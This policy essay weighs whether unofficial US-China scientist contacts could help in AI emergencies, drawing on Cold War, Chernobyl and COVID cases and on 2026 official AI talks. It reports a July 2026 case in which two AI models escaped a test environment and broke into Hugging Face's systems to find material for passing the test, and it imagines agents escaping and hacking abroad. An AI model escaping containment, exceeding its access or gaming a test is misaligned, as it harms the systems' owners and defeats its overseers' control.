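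The trust that calmed the Chinese is also awkward for the insurance argument, because it was between two serving generals who had met through the official contacts that China would suspend two years later. Milley reportedly reminded Li that they had known each other for five years. However, Trump had five defence secretaries and acting secretaries in four years, as a Chinese commentator complained to the South China Morning Post, so such personal relationships were scarce.

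Unofficial channels were already at risk of closing. Beijing reportedly told retired officers and other experts, the kind of people who attend Track II meetings, not to comment on coverage of the American election. The signals may have got through because officials authorised them. The dialogue best suited to the subject was the main unofficial nuclear talks with China. The Pentagon had stopped funding those talks in 2019, after Chinese participation declined, according to a paper by CGSR, a research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory.

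Milley called Li again on 8 January 2021, two days after Trump's supporters stormed the Capitol. When the calls became public, Trump and some Republicans accused Milley of disloyalty. His spokesman said he had coordinated all such calls with the rest of the government, according to Axios' *Pentagon confirms top general reassured China during last days of Trump* (2021). A computer scientist who makes such a call privately should expect worse treatment, because Milley's calls were official.

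### Messages during the Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war, a group of prominent Soviet citizens was in Massachusetts for one of the Dartmouth Conferences. The magazine editor Norman Cousins had started these unofficial meetings after President Eisenhower asked him to approach the Soviets. The group was arriving in Andover when John F. Kennedy announced on television that he would blockade Cuba.

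In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Norman Cousins* (1986), Cousins said that the Americans offered to put their guests on the next plane home, but the Soviets chose to stay. The meeting then became what he called a minor clearing house, and the participants passed on a message from Nikita Khrushchev. Pope John XXIII asked them to find out whether each government would welcome an appeal from him for Soviet ships to turn back and the Americans to lift the blockade. Cousins said that Khrushchev agreed. Kennedy was grateful but replied that the issue was the missiles already in Cuba, not the ships.

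Cousins was remembering events from 24 years earlier, and some of his details are wrong. He put Kennedy's speech on a Sunday, but it was on Monday 22 October, as The Saturday Evening Post (1962) reported a few weeks later. He also recalled that Kennedy set a deadline of six o'clock on Saturday and that the group heard of Khrushchev's surrender on the radio just before then, but Kennedy announced the end of the crisis on Sunday 28 October, according to the JFK Library's *On the Brink*.

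The story's basic outline is more believable than its dramatic details. *Dartmouth Gives Its Name to U.S.—Soviet Understanding* (Graham, 1973) also places the meeting in the middle of the crisis, but Cousins was Graham's source too. Vassar College's chronology entry *October 19, 1972* (1972) describes a Catholic priest, Father Morlion, as an intermediary between the Pope and Kennedy during the week of the meeting. This fits the story but doesn't confirm what happened at Andover.

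If Cousins was right, an unofficial group carried proposals between the pope, Kennedy and Khrushchev within days. This probably didn't change the outcome. Kennedy declined the proposed bargain, and he and Khrushchev settled the crisis through their own letters and Robert Kennedy's private talks with the Soviet ambassador.

The contact was more useful once the danger had passed. Cousins went to Moscow that December on the Pope's behalf and persuaded Khrushchev to release a Ukrainian archbishop. In the spring Kennedy asked him to go back and settle the dispute over how many inspections a nuclear test ban would need. Khrushchev accused the Americans of wanting to spy, and on the second day Cousins got ready to leave. By Cousins' account, Khrushchev then asked him to sit down and agreed to start again.

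The Soviet leadership could also act very quickly on an unofficial meeting when it liked what it heard, so these channels are not inherently slow. Graham reports that a 1971 Dartmouth Conference in Kiev ended at 11 p.m., and at 12:30 a.m. Soviet officials asked four American trade specialists to fly to Moscow because the prime minister wanted to see them.

### Chernobyl and the coronavirus genome

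A private warning would have been valuable after the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station on 26 April 1986. Soviet and Western scientists had been meeting at the Pugwash conferences for almost 29 years, but as far as anyone knows, none of the Soviet scientists called their Western colleagues. The outside world found out two days later, when instruments at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation. The Soviet government made a short announcement that evening.

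Private contacts brought in medical help after the Chernobyl explosion. The Soviet government declined Washington's offer of assistance but accepted one from Robert Gale, a bone-marrow specialist in Los Angeles. Gale made his offer through Armand Hammer, an American oil executive who had known Soviet leaders since Lenin. He reached Moscow six days after the explosion and worked with Soviet doctors who gave bone-marrow transplants to 13 patients. Most of the patients died, and specialists came to doubt that the transplants had helped the few who lived. The full explanation of the accident came through official channels, when a Soviet delegation presented it in Vienna in August.

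By accepting a private doctor, Moscow got foreign help without admitting that it needed anything from the American government. The opening was small, but a visiting doctor could see patients whom no American official would have met. The disaster did not end other contacts either. Less than four weeks after the explosion, American environmentalists were in Moscow proposing the seismic stations they built that summer.

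The release of the first genome of the COVID-19 virus is the best example of scientists moving faster than their governments. Zhang Yongzhen, a virologist in Shanghai, received a sample from a patient in Wuhan on 3 January 2020, and his team sequenced the virus in two days. China's health authorities had told laboratories not to publish results about the new disease without permission. On 11 January Edward Holmes, a virologist at the University of Sydney who had worked with Zhang for years, called him and asked to release the sequence. Zhang agreed, and Holmes posted it on a public website within about an hour of receiving the file.

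Laboratories around the world could now design tests. Moderna, an American company, settled on the sequence for its vaccine two days later. The Chinese authorities shared sequences of their own within about a day of Holmes's post. He may therefore have saved only a short time, although they may have hurried because a sequence was already public. The authorities closed Zhang's laboratory the day after the release, for what they called rectification.

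Zhang and Holmes had published papers together, and each knew how the other worked. That was enough for Zhang to entrust Holmes with the data, without a dialogue about pandemics or a conference funded by a foundation. Their success supports the premise that trust between individuals can be decisive in an emergency, but it does not show that diplomatic meetings are the best way to create that trust. The case also involved China and Australia, and a disease rather than a suspected attack. A scientist who released military data in the same way would risk much more than Zhang, who risked his laboratory.

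### After the invasion of Ukraine

Democracies close channels too, as they did after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology ended its partnership with Skoltech, a research university in Moscow, the day after the invasion began. Many other Western institutions cut their links with Russia that spring. In April, Russia closed the Moscow office of the Carnegie Endowment, where Russian and American experts had been meeting for almost 30 years.

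The official channels between the United States and Russia held up better. Within about a week, the two militaries opened a telephone line to prevent accidental clashes. In November, CIA director William Burns met his Russian counterpart in Turkey and warned him about the consequences of using nuclear weapons. In this case, governments that feared a nuclear war kept talking, while universities and think tanks, which were under pressure to take a stand, withdrew. The insurance argument is based on the opposite pattern, in which official channels close first and unofficial ones survive.

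Some unofficial contact continued during the war in Ukraine. In April 2023, 14 months into the war, three former American officials, Richard Haass, Charles Kupchan and Thomas Graham, reportedly met the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, in New York to explore how negotiations might begin. They informed the White House, which had not asked them to go. The meeting had no visible effect on the fighting. Private talks can have effects that outsiders do not see, but nobody has described any from it.

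### Which tasks the channels have managed

The table sorts these cases by what the people involved were trying to do.

| Task | Who contacted whom | How fast | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying a warning | Chinese officials to the Pentagon, through unofficial dialogues, 2020 | Possibly months | Helped prompt official calls, according to one unnamed former official |
| Carrying a warning | Nobody, as far as we know, after Chernobyl, 1986 | – | Swedish instruments raised the alarm |
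| Explaining an event | Chinese and American experts, after Pelosi's visit, 2022–23 | Months | Each side heard the other's grievances; military contacts stayed shut |
| Sharing data | Zhang to Holmes, 2020 | Six days from sequence to release | Work on tests and vaccines could begin |
| Sharing expertise | Gale to Moscow, through Hammer, 1986 | Six days | Transplants, with little benefit to patients |
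| Negotiating | The Pope, Kennedy and Khrushchev, through the Andover meeting, 1962 | Days | Kennedy declined the proposal |
| Negotiating | Former US officials and Lavrov, 2023 | 14 months into the war | Nothing visible |

Sharing data has the best record because other laboratories could check the genome for themselves, without having to trust Zhang's motives or wait for a president's decision. Negotiation has the worst record because it needs authority, which unofficial participants lack by definition. Explaining an event falls in between. It requires someone who knows what happened and is free to say so, and in a crisis governments restrict both access to information and freedom to speak.

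The cases are few and uneven. The 2020 warning and most of the Andover story each rest on one witness's account, so calculating a success rate would be unwise.

### Messages that mislead

Critics worry that backchannels will make a crisis worse by carrying false or garbled messages. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 provides a possible example. On 26 October the American television reporter John Scali met Aleksandr Feklisov, a Soviet intelligence officer in Washington, and reported back a proposal to end the crisis, which American officials took for an offer from Moscow. Feklisov later said that the Kremlin had not sent him and that the idea had come from Scali. Scali vigorously denied that the idea was his. The proposal resembled the eventual settlement, so the confusion did little harm, but it could have been dangerous if the Kremlin's position had been different.

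A government can also mislead on purpose. Founders Pledge warns that participants may exaggerate their country's military abilities, and one person Ruhl interviewed said some dialogues are "stacked with collectors" from Chinese intelligence. In 2020, Esper and Milley reportedly recommended postponing exercises in the Pacific because Beijing was worried. If Chinese officials had only pretended to be afraid, they would have won a small military concession with a few private conversations.

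Ruhl replies that nobody has to take such messages on trust. Organisers can question participants after each meeting about what they heard, ask for evidence, compare claims across several dialogues and keep their governments informed. Intelligence agencies can check claims against satellite images and other sources. These precautions are sensible for ordinary meetings, but most take days or weeks. Ruhl also says that coordination between dialogues is very limited, so in an emergency an official might have to rely on a single telephone call, with nothing to compare it to.

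Official messages can also be false. Four days before Kennedy's speech, the Soviet foreign minister told him at the White House that Soviet aid to Cuba was purely defensive. It therefore makes sense to compare an unofficial message with whatever else a government has, which may be a false statement from an ambassador or no reply at all.

The harm a false message can do also depends on what the recipient is being asked to do. In 2020 the message was that China was afraid, and the Pentagon could respond with a telephone call, which would have done little harm if the fear had been invented. But a scientist who calls with the reassurance that a feared attack is not coming is asking the other government to lower its guard, and it would be reckless to do that on her word alone.

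## What could scientists' contacts add in an AI emergency?

During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy's advisers had photographs of the missile sites that the scientists who attended Pugwash lacked. In an AI emergency, outside scientists may know more than officials, since much of the expertise is outside government. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, calls this an "expertise-authority gap". Her centre at Tsinghua runs the dialogue with Brookings, so it has an interest in the idea that governments need outside experts. But Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes a similar gap within both the Chinese and American systems, where the people who know most about testing AI models often lack authority.

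### Four emergencies

Suppose AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, escape a company's test and start breaking into computers abroad. An incident involving many copies of a system would almost certainly cross borders, according to *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026). A foreign government would need to know whose agents they were, what they were trying to do and how to stop them. The developer's engineers could help with the last two questions, but only after somebody had identified the developer.

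Scientists' contacts could be useful if an AI system took hours or days to do serious harm, but there might be much less time. In *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, Ruhl (2024) imagines that China learns of an AI system in a third country that is accumulating resources on the stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure. He writes that Washington and Beijing might have only minutes to avert a catastrophe. Scientists would be no help then, because they would still be trying to reach each other.

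A malfunction that looks like an attack could be just as urgent. In another of Ruhl's examples, an American drone loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and the US military wants China to know that the drone's actions are unintended. Xiao names false warnings and unintended cyber operations as other possible triggers. The other government would need to know within minutes or hours whether anyone had ordered the action and whether more would follow. Military commanders and the weapon's manufacturer would have that information, but a university scientist almost certainly would not.

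The danger might instead come from a model that anyone can download. Suppose American testers find that a free Chinese model gives real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. The company that made it cannot recall the downloaded copies, but it can stop distributing the model and fix the next version. It would need to know within a day or two which versions were dangerous and how the testers found out. Both governments have an interest in preventing such misuse. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* reports that, after the May 2026 summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep such models away from non-state actors.

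Scientists could be particularly useful before an AI system has caused harm, because formal reporting rules may not cover early warning signs. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that some events should trigger an international response before anyone is hurt, including help with weapons of mass destruction and the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. But the European Union's AI Act and California's law on advanced AI mostly require companies to report only after harm has occurred. A scientist can call a colleague about a worrying test result that doesn't meet the legal threshold for reporting.

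The call would need care, though. Sheehan (2026) warns in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* that working out how to test for a new ability can be very close to working out how to build it. An American who explained the test too fully might teach the listener how to make the model more dangerous.

The fourth emergency is the suspected unsafe training run that Founders Pledge used to illustrate a backchannel. Beijing might well be the worried party. The Chinese Communist Party probably fears an American company rushing out an uncontrollable model more than it fears China's own laboratories, according to Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Beijing would want to know whether the run was really happening, what capabilities the developers expected, and what would make them stop. Training a large model takes weeks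 or months, so Beijing would probably have days to ask. But only the company's executives and some of its engineers could answer, and they would have commercial reasons to refuse.

Scientists therefore tend to know less about the emergencies that leave more time to talk. They would have time to discuss a training run, for example, but would probably know too little about it or be unable to share what they knew. They seem best placed to help with escaped agents that spread over hours and with dangerous models that are already public.

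### The Hugging Face incident

A case from July 2026 gives some idea of what the first day of such an emergency might be like. AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, and the attack spread through those systems over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported more than 17,000 recorded events in the attack. The company did not yet know which model was behind it.

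Five days later OpenAI announced that the agents were its own. Two of its models had escaped from a test environment and gone to Hugging Face to look for information that would help them pass the test, according to *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026). Both companies were American, and neither had any reason to suspect the other of an act of war. If the victim had been a Chinese power company, it would have been dangerous for Beijing to spend five days wondering who was behind the attack.

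Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. It instead used GLM-5.2, a free model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own computers. Xiao cites this as evidence that international cooperation is important when AI fails unexpectedly.

That is a stretch, because nobody in China had to do anything. Z.ai had already released the model, so Hugging Face could use it without calling a Chinese scientist or asking Beijing's permission. No government could have shut off this help that weekend, which is an advantage over a personal contact. But the same free availability causes trouble when a published model turns out to be dangerous. The incident is better evidence that the source of an attack can be hard to identify than that scientists' contacts would help.

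### A Friday night, hour by hour

In the following example, the victim is instead a Chinese cloud-computing company. Agents escape from a test at an American AI company late on a Friday night, Beijing time, and break into the Chinese company's systems. The two governments have an AI incident line staffed at all hours. In one version of the example, that line is the only channel available, while in the other, a few American and Chinese scientists who have met for years also have permission to call each other. All the times are invented.

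| Hour | Government line alone | Government line plus scientists |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The Chinese company detects the attack and tells its regulator. | The same. |
| 2 | Beijing asks whether the agents are American. The duty officer in Washington doesn't know. | The same, but a Chinese scientist also calls an American colleague and describes how the agents behave. |
| 3 | US officials start calling AI companies. | The American recognises the kind of test and tells officials which two companies to call first. |
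| 5 | They are still calling. | The right company finds its agents and begins to shut them down. |
| 9 | The right company finds its agents. Washington tells Beijing that it was an accident. | The scientists have gone through the company's explanation together, and the Chinese company is checking it against its own records. |
| 12 | Beijing looks for experts who can judge the explanation. | Beijing has some evidence of an accident that doesn't depend on Washington's word. |
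| 24 | The experts' questions and the answers have gone back and forth, and the Chinese company checks its records. | Officials are discussing compensation and how to prevent a repeat. |

In this example, the scientists' help gets Beijing evidence it can verify about 15 hours sooner. The figure is only illustrative, but the example shows that scientists might save time by helping to find the right laboratory and then to judge its explanation.

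A well-designed line could do much of the first job without them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, already has agreements with the main American developers, so its staff should know whom to call. The Chinese side may be harder for an American to navigate. Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* describes the Cyberspace Administration of China as the main regulator of AI models, with a direct link to the top leadership but apparently little experience discussing technical matters with foreign officials. The people best placed to talk to Americans often have little power. A Chinese scientist who knew both groups could help an American caller reach the right one sooner.

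A government also can't use the line to share information it doesn't have. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies have two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). American nuclear plants must notify their regulator within 1 to 24 hours, depending on severity. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a 24-hour limit for AI companies. Even under that stricter rule, the American company in the example could wait until the agents had been loose for a day before telling the government. A scientist who called a friend at the company might learn of the problem much earlier, if the friend was free to talk.

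### Judging whether an explanation is true

Scientists could make their most distinctive contribution when Beijing had to decide whether to believe an American claim that an AI incident was an accident. They could help without trusting the American government. Sheehan argues that dialogue builds confidence in the other side's understanding of a risk rather than in its intentions, because people who have thought seriously about a danger talk about it differently from people who haven't. A Chinese scientist who had spent years discussing AI tests with an American would be more likely to notice an answer that made no technical sense.

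Better still, the scientist could suggest a way to check the explanation. If the agents had escaped from a test and were looking for its answers, the Chinese company's records should show them searching for material about the test and ignoring more valuable secrets. Suppose a Chinese official initially thinks an accident and an attack are equally likely. If there is an 80% chance of finding that pattern after an accident and a 10% chance after an attack, finding it should raise the official's estimate of the probability of an accident from 50% to 89%.

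A clever attacker could fake the pattern. If the chance of seeing it after an attack is 40% instead of 10%, the probability of an accident rises only to 67%. That might justify delaying retaliation for a few hours while officials look for more evidence, but it wouldn't rule out an attack.

The scientists could also help the governments avoid wording that might be misunderstood. Scientists who knew that the two sides define "loss of control" differently might suggest stating instead that the agents had left their test environment without being told to, and whether the company had stopped all of them. Kimmel, in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, points out a similar problem with "secure and controllable", a phrase Xi Jinping uses about AI. It can refer to protecting users, or to protecting China's technology and security against foreigners.

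### What scientists cannot supply

The scientists in the example would often not know the answer to the question a minister most wanted to ask. They would not know whether an American intelligence agency had noticed the break-in and used it to steal data, or whether the Chinese military was preparing to retaliate. If they did know, telling the other side could be a crime.

Companies would keep secrets too. Their engineers might need to explain what an unreleased model could do, which would be useful to competitors. Companies would also have to consider lawsuits. After the Hugging Face break-in, attorneys general in some American states opened investigations into OpenAI, according to the Center for American Progress. A company's lawyers could easily tell its staff not to talk to anyone, especially an indirect contact in Beijing.

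Above all, scientists have no authority to order a company to shut down its agents or to promise that a government won't retaliate. Sullivan, who was Joe Biden's national security adviser, has written that there is no substitute for direct talks between governments. If there were a dialogue but no official channel, two well-informed scientists could agree that the attack was probably an accident, but they would then have to try to reach senior officials.

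### Designs for an official line

Several researchers have proposed official channels for AI incidents, and the designs leave different amounts of work for unofficial ones.

In June 2024, Ruhl suggested a hotline for both civilian and military AI. It could be a new line or an explicit agreement to discuss AI incidents on existing ones. He takes the idea from the Soviet-American hotline of 1963 and a 1971 agreement in which the two countries promised to tell each other about nuclear accidents and certain planned missile launches. An AI version could require notice of major training runs and new AI-enabled military systems. If governments kept to it, scientists would have less need to ask each other about secret projects. Ruhl gives scientists no part in the calls. He says leaders would need a shared habit of using the line, because China has a record of ignoring calls.

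Godek and Elmgren, at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, want a standing dialogue as well as emergency procedures. Officials would agree on definitions, share information routinely, set up a way to notify each other of incidents, and review each incident afterwards. Subgroups would include technical officials, industry representatives and cybersecurity specialists. The official dialogue would take over much of the unofficial dialogues' current work, including the glossary. Academics and former officials would then mainly try out ideas that governments were not ready to discuss, and keep in contact if the official dialogue stopped.

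Official talks might well stop in a crisis. Godek and Elmgren model their plan on the US-China military maritime talks, which they cite as evidence that the two countries can keep talking about shared risks. But China cancelled those talks after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. They later resumed, which is encouraging for a standing dialogue but much less so for an emergency line.

A lighter design from the same institute is meant to reduce that risk. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh propose running the line through civilian agencies because military channels may be more vulnerable to political shocks. One option is for the State Department and CAISI to run the US end, and for the foreign ministry and the Cyberspace Administration to run the Chinese end. The line would carry only technical facts, and governments would use it regularly between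 emergencies to keep it active. It would improve on the existing defence telephone link, which, they note, needs 48 hours' notice to set up a call.

However, Elmgren and Koh would not use their line for attribution (deciding who was responsible), and would leave clearly hostile acts by states to other channels. These limits make the line easier for both governments to accept. But in the Friday-night example, Beijing first asks who was responsible, and nobody yet knows whether the act is hostile. Officials might hesitate over which channel to use when speed mattered most. Scientists could discuss whether the technical evidence looked like an accident, but they could not settle the question for their governments.

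The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank in Washington, proposed an "AI red phone" for sharing urgent safety concerns in real time. It gives less detail about who would answer, and it admits that such phones have a mixed record between the two countries. Its plan gives people outside government a larger role than the other plans do. A separate working group on slowing AI development would include scientists, companies and non-governmental safety groups as well as officials. If the governments refused to engage, the think tank says, companies, other countries and civil society should continue the discussion until conditions improved. This supports unofficial dialogues as a way to keep future talks possible, rather than as a way to respond to an emergency.

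All these plans assume that scientists and companies matter, but their knowledge of a particular AI system is the hardest thing to replace. Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the alert system the two governments discussed in September 2026 included no private companies. Scientists with friends in those companies might partly fill the gap, although it would be safer to add the companies' own security teams to the contact list.

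### From a series of meetings to an emergency contact

The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body for the leading AI developers, distinguishes between sharing information, which is continuous and depends on relationships, and reporting incidents, which starts when an event meets set criteria. The dialogues are built for sharing information. To be useful in an emergency at any hour, they would also need some of the routine procedures of incident reporting.

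The scientists would first need a list of the people responsible for calling each other in an emergency. Otherwise, 40 people on two delegations could know one another and each assume that somebody else will call. The list should include people who understand cyberattacks, biology and military systems, and at least one person on each side who can reach a senior official directly. It needs checking every few months because people change jobs.

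The contacts have to be reachable outside office hours, since Beijing is 12 or 13 hours ahead of Washington and a normal working day in one city falls at night in the other. After its weekend break-in, Hugging Face similarly changed its alarms so that a serious one reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day of the week. Listing several people in each country would also help. If each person has a 50% chance of answering within an hour, the chance of reaching someone in both countries is 25% with one person on each side and 77% with three, provided that any of the Americans can work with any of the Chinese.

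Getting permission to talk is the hardest part. Both governments would have to agree beforehand who could call, which subjects they could discuss and whom they had to inform. Companies would also have to decide what their employees could disclose. Without these agreements, careful scientists would spend the first hours of an emergency asking for approval, and others might break the law. Xiao also wants assurances that researchers who take part in technical exchanges in good faith won't have trouble travelling afterwards.

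A government that has approved a list of scientists who may make contact in a crisis also knows whom to silence. Advance permission makes the contact faster and easier for officials to believe, but less independent of the official line. Organisers probably have to accept this, because although an unauthorised call might get through when an authorised one could not, the official who received it would have good reason to ignore it.

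Finally, the people on the list should practise. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) looks at whether governments have emergency plans that cover AI, arrangements between agencies, exercises with AI scenarios and reviews after real incidents. The organisers of a dialogue could run a much smaller exercise by phoning everyone without warning on a Sunday and giving them an invented incident to explain. They could also replay a real incident. Gomez and colleagues tested their criteria on ten incidents by asking what evidence was available at different times and whether it would have triggered an international response. The criteria called for a response to five incidents and a lesser alert for two, and screened out the other three. One of those three involved military AI, which existing rules often exclude, so a reporting system built on those rules could miss a malfunction that looks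 like an attack.

Officials should take part in some of these exercises. Kimmel asked seven former US officials and six people involved in unofficial dialogues or AI safety to rate 12 possible subjects for official talks. The former officials thought progress was more likely than not on only two, while the second group was more optimistic about nearly all of them and considered them more urgent. The sample is tiny and came mostly from Kimmel's own contacts. Still, an official who suspects that scientists are excitable and has never worked with one is unlikely to act on a scientist's call.

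As far as is publicly known, no AI dialogue has specific people to contact in an emergency, phone numbers that someone answers at night, or permission from both governments to use them. Organisers might keep such arrangements private, and many participants surely have each other's mobile numbers. The closest known thing to a rehearsal is the role-play about a faulty weapon at the talks DefenseScoop covered. It tested whether the players would believe an explanation, but not whether they could reach anyone to ask for one.

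## Were the contacts used when official AI talks resumed in 2026?

The unofficial dialogues continued while the two governments were not discussing AI. When official talks resumed in 2026, they offered the first chance to see whether contacts that had outlasted such a break were useful. By early December, the governments had taken up several ideas that dialogue participants had recommended, but as far as is publicly known, no official on either side had credited a dialogue with any of them.

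### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. A May 2026 newsletter article, *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, describes the period after the Geneva meeting as a two-year freeze on direct talks about AI safety.

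The freeze on official AI talks began to lift when Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. China's foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ranked the agreement among the visit's three most important achievements, alongside trade and investment, and said talks could start within four to eight weeks.

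The official talks took about 18 weeks to begin. China's commerce ministry confirmed that the two governments held the first AI session in September, during a round of trade negotiations in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Lim and Kok reported that on 20 September, after meeting the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York, Bessent said the United States had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, but did not explain how it would work.

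Xi's state visit to Washington a few days later ended without a formal AI agreement, but late on Friday 25 September the White House published a fact sheet with two commitments on AI. The countries would hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, meeting again by November, and would set up a channel for communicating about incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Berkowitz noted that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. Nearly eight weeks later, public statements still did not specify who would staff it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

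Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the two had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) gives a vaguer Chinese account, in which Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's security risks and keep it under human control, with no mention of military decisions. The same day, Trump rejected global regulation of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

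It is not clear whether the round of talks due in November took place. On 24 November, the caption to Gilad Abiri's opinion article in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("What should the US-China AI dialogue discuss next?", 2026), still described the round as scheduled for that month. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Ideas that officials took up

The incident channel is the strongest candidate for an idea that passed from the unofficial dialogues to the official talks. On 12 May, just before the Beijing summit, Xiao Qian of the Tsinghua centre that runs the dialogue with Brookings suggested four kinds of cooperation: technical exchanges on how to evaluate AI safety, exercises based on AI scenarios, discussions of terminology and risk, and ways to communicate about incidents. The US government publicly backed two of these within six months. In a speech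 on 10 November, Bessent said the two countries had agreed on a direct channel for serious incidents and that he expected them to exchange good practice on testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

A third may have reached the agenda too. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will the US and China discuss at their November AI dialogue?"), published by the Chinese state-media account Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天) after the September summit, set out what the next round could cover. It put a shared classification of AI risks first, because the two sides could hardly coordinate if they disagreed about what counted as a major risk or a severe loss of control. It then listed rules for reporting incidents, including which incidents to report, how quickly, and the consequences of failing to report them. Its writer had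 spoken to core participants in the unofficial US-China dialogues and to someone connected with the Chinese negotiating team.

These similarities are weaker evidence than they look. Christian Ruhl had proposed an AI hotline in June 2024, and researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy had published their own designs. Cai Cuihong, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, recommended incident reporting and early warning two days after Xiao did. Anyone who remembered the Soviet-American hotline of 1963 could have had the same idea. The American government also proposed the notification system, so Xiao's article in China is not an obvious source for it. Officials could have found the idea in print without going to a meeting, as they could with the argument against missile defence in the 1960s.

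A more distinctive borrowing would be much better evidence that the dialogues influenced the official agenda. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose we start with a 30% chance that they did. If an incident channel had a 70% chance of appearing with their influence and a 50% chance without it, its appearance would raise our estimate only to about 38%. If an unusual definition from the Brookings-Tsinghua glossary had a 20% chance of appearing in an official text with their influence and a 1% chance without it, its appearance would raise our estimate to about 90%. No such phrase has appeared in the published commitments.

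The official vocabulary moved away from the experts'. The White House said the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", or SI, Trump's preferred term. Its statement announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both this statement and the Chinese government's version, which refers to AI throughout. Both governments evidently mean the same thing for now. But researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people, so a future official could argue that an ordinary chatbot's misbehaviour was not an "SI incident".

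The agreement Bessent described in November has a similar problem. He said humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and then that SI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". Only the first phrase could cover a drone choosing its route. The experts who compared American and Chinese definitions of human control had worked on this problem, so the inconsistent wording makes it more likely that nobody asked them, or that nobody had time to use their answer.

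The agreement resembles a suggestion by Sun Chenghao, a research fellow at the Tsinghua centre. In May he proposed building on the 2024 nuclear understanding by bringing in other nuclear powers and working out detailed ways to assess and control the risks. The two presidents instead seem to have extended the principle to other weapons without adding detail. They could easily have done that by working from the 2024 text alone.

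### People who moved between the tracks

There is even less sign of people moving from unofficial to official talks. Bessent and He Lifeng, who led the September meeting, are both economic officials, and no public account mentions a veteran of the unofficial dialogues in either delegation. This is at most weak evidence against the dialogues, because governments rarely name the people who brief ministers, and participants who want to be asked again have good reason not to discuss their role.

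One unofficial meeting did have a direct link to the Chinese leadership. On 25 August, a month before the Washington summit, the Communist Party's International Department and the Asia Society, an American non-profit, hosted the Track 1.5 dialogue in Beijing, and the department's head gave the keynote speech. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold third Track 1.5 Dialogue in Beijing* (2026), participants called for cooperation in several areas, including health care, AI and food security. They also spoke of carrying out what the two presidents had already agreed. The leaders seem to have influenced the dialogue more than it influenced them.

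The three American researchers went to Beijing about two weeks before the May summit, but there is no public evidence that anything they heard or said reached the negotiators. The timing makes a link seem more plausible in this case, although officials had been preparing the summit for months.

### Why the governments wanted to talk

The opening has good explanations that don't involve the dialogues. One is alarm about what hackers and terrorists could do with new AI models, the danger Bessent stressed after the Beijing summit. Two days before the summit ended, an essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of the country's oldest foreign-policy think tanks, cited the American company Anthropic's Mythos model as a sign of how fast capabilities were advancing.

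Events after May probably added to the alarm. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and in September Kimmel wrote that AI security incidents had been coming faster since the presidents met. The break-in could well explain why Washington was proposing an incident notification system by September, though it came two months too late to explain why the presidents agreed to talk.

Trade is the other obvious explanation for the resumption of AI talks. The first AI session took place within the trade negotiations, under the officials who ran them. By November 2026, Trump and Xi had met three times that year and planned a fourth meeting, and their aides needed something to announce at each. The May and September summits also produced a plan to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods and an extension of the trade truce to 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even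 as trade, tech disputes linger*). AI talks were easy to add to such a package. Kimmel warns that either government might want talks to fill out a summit document, look responsible or delay binding rules.

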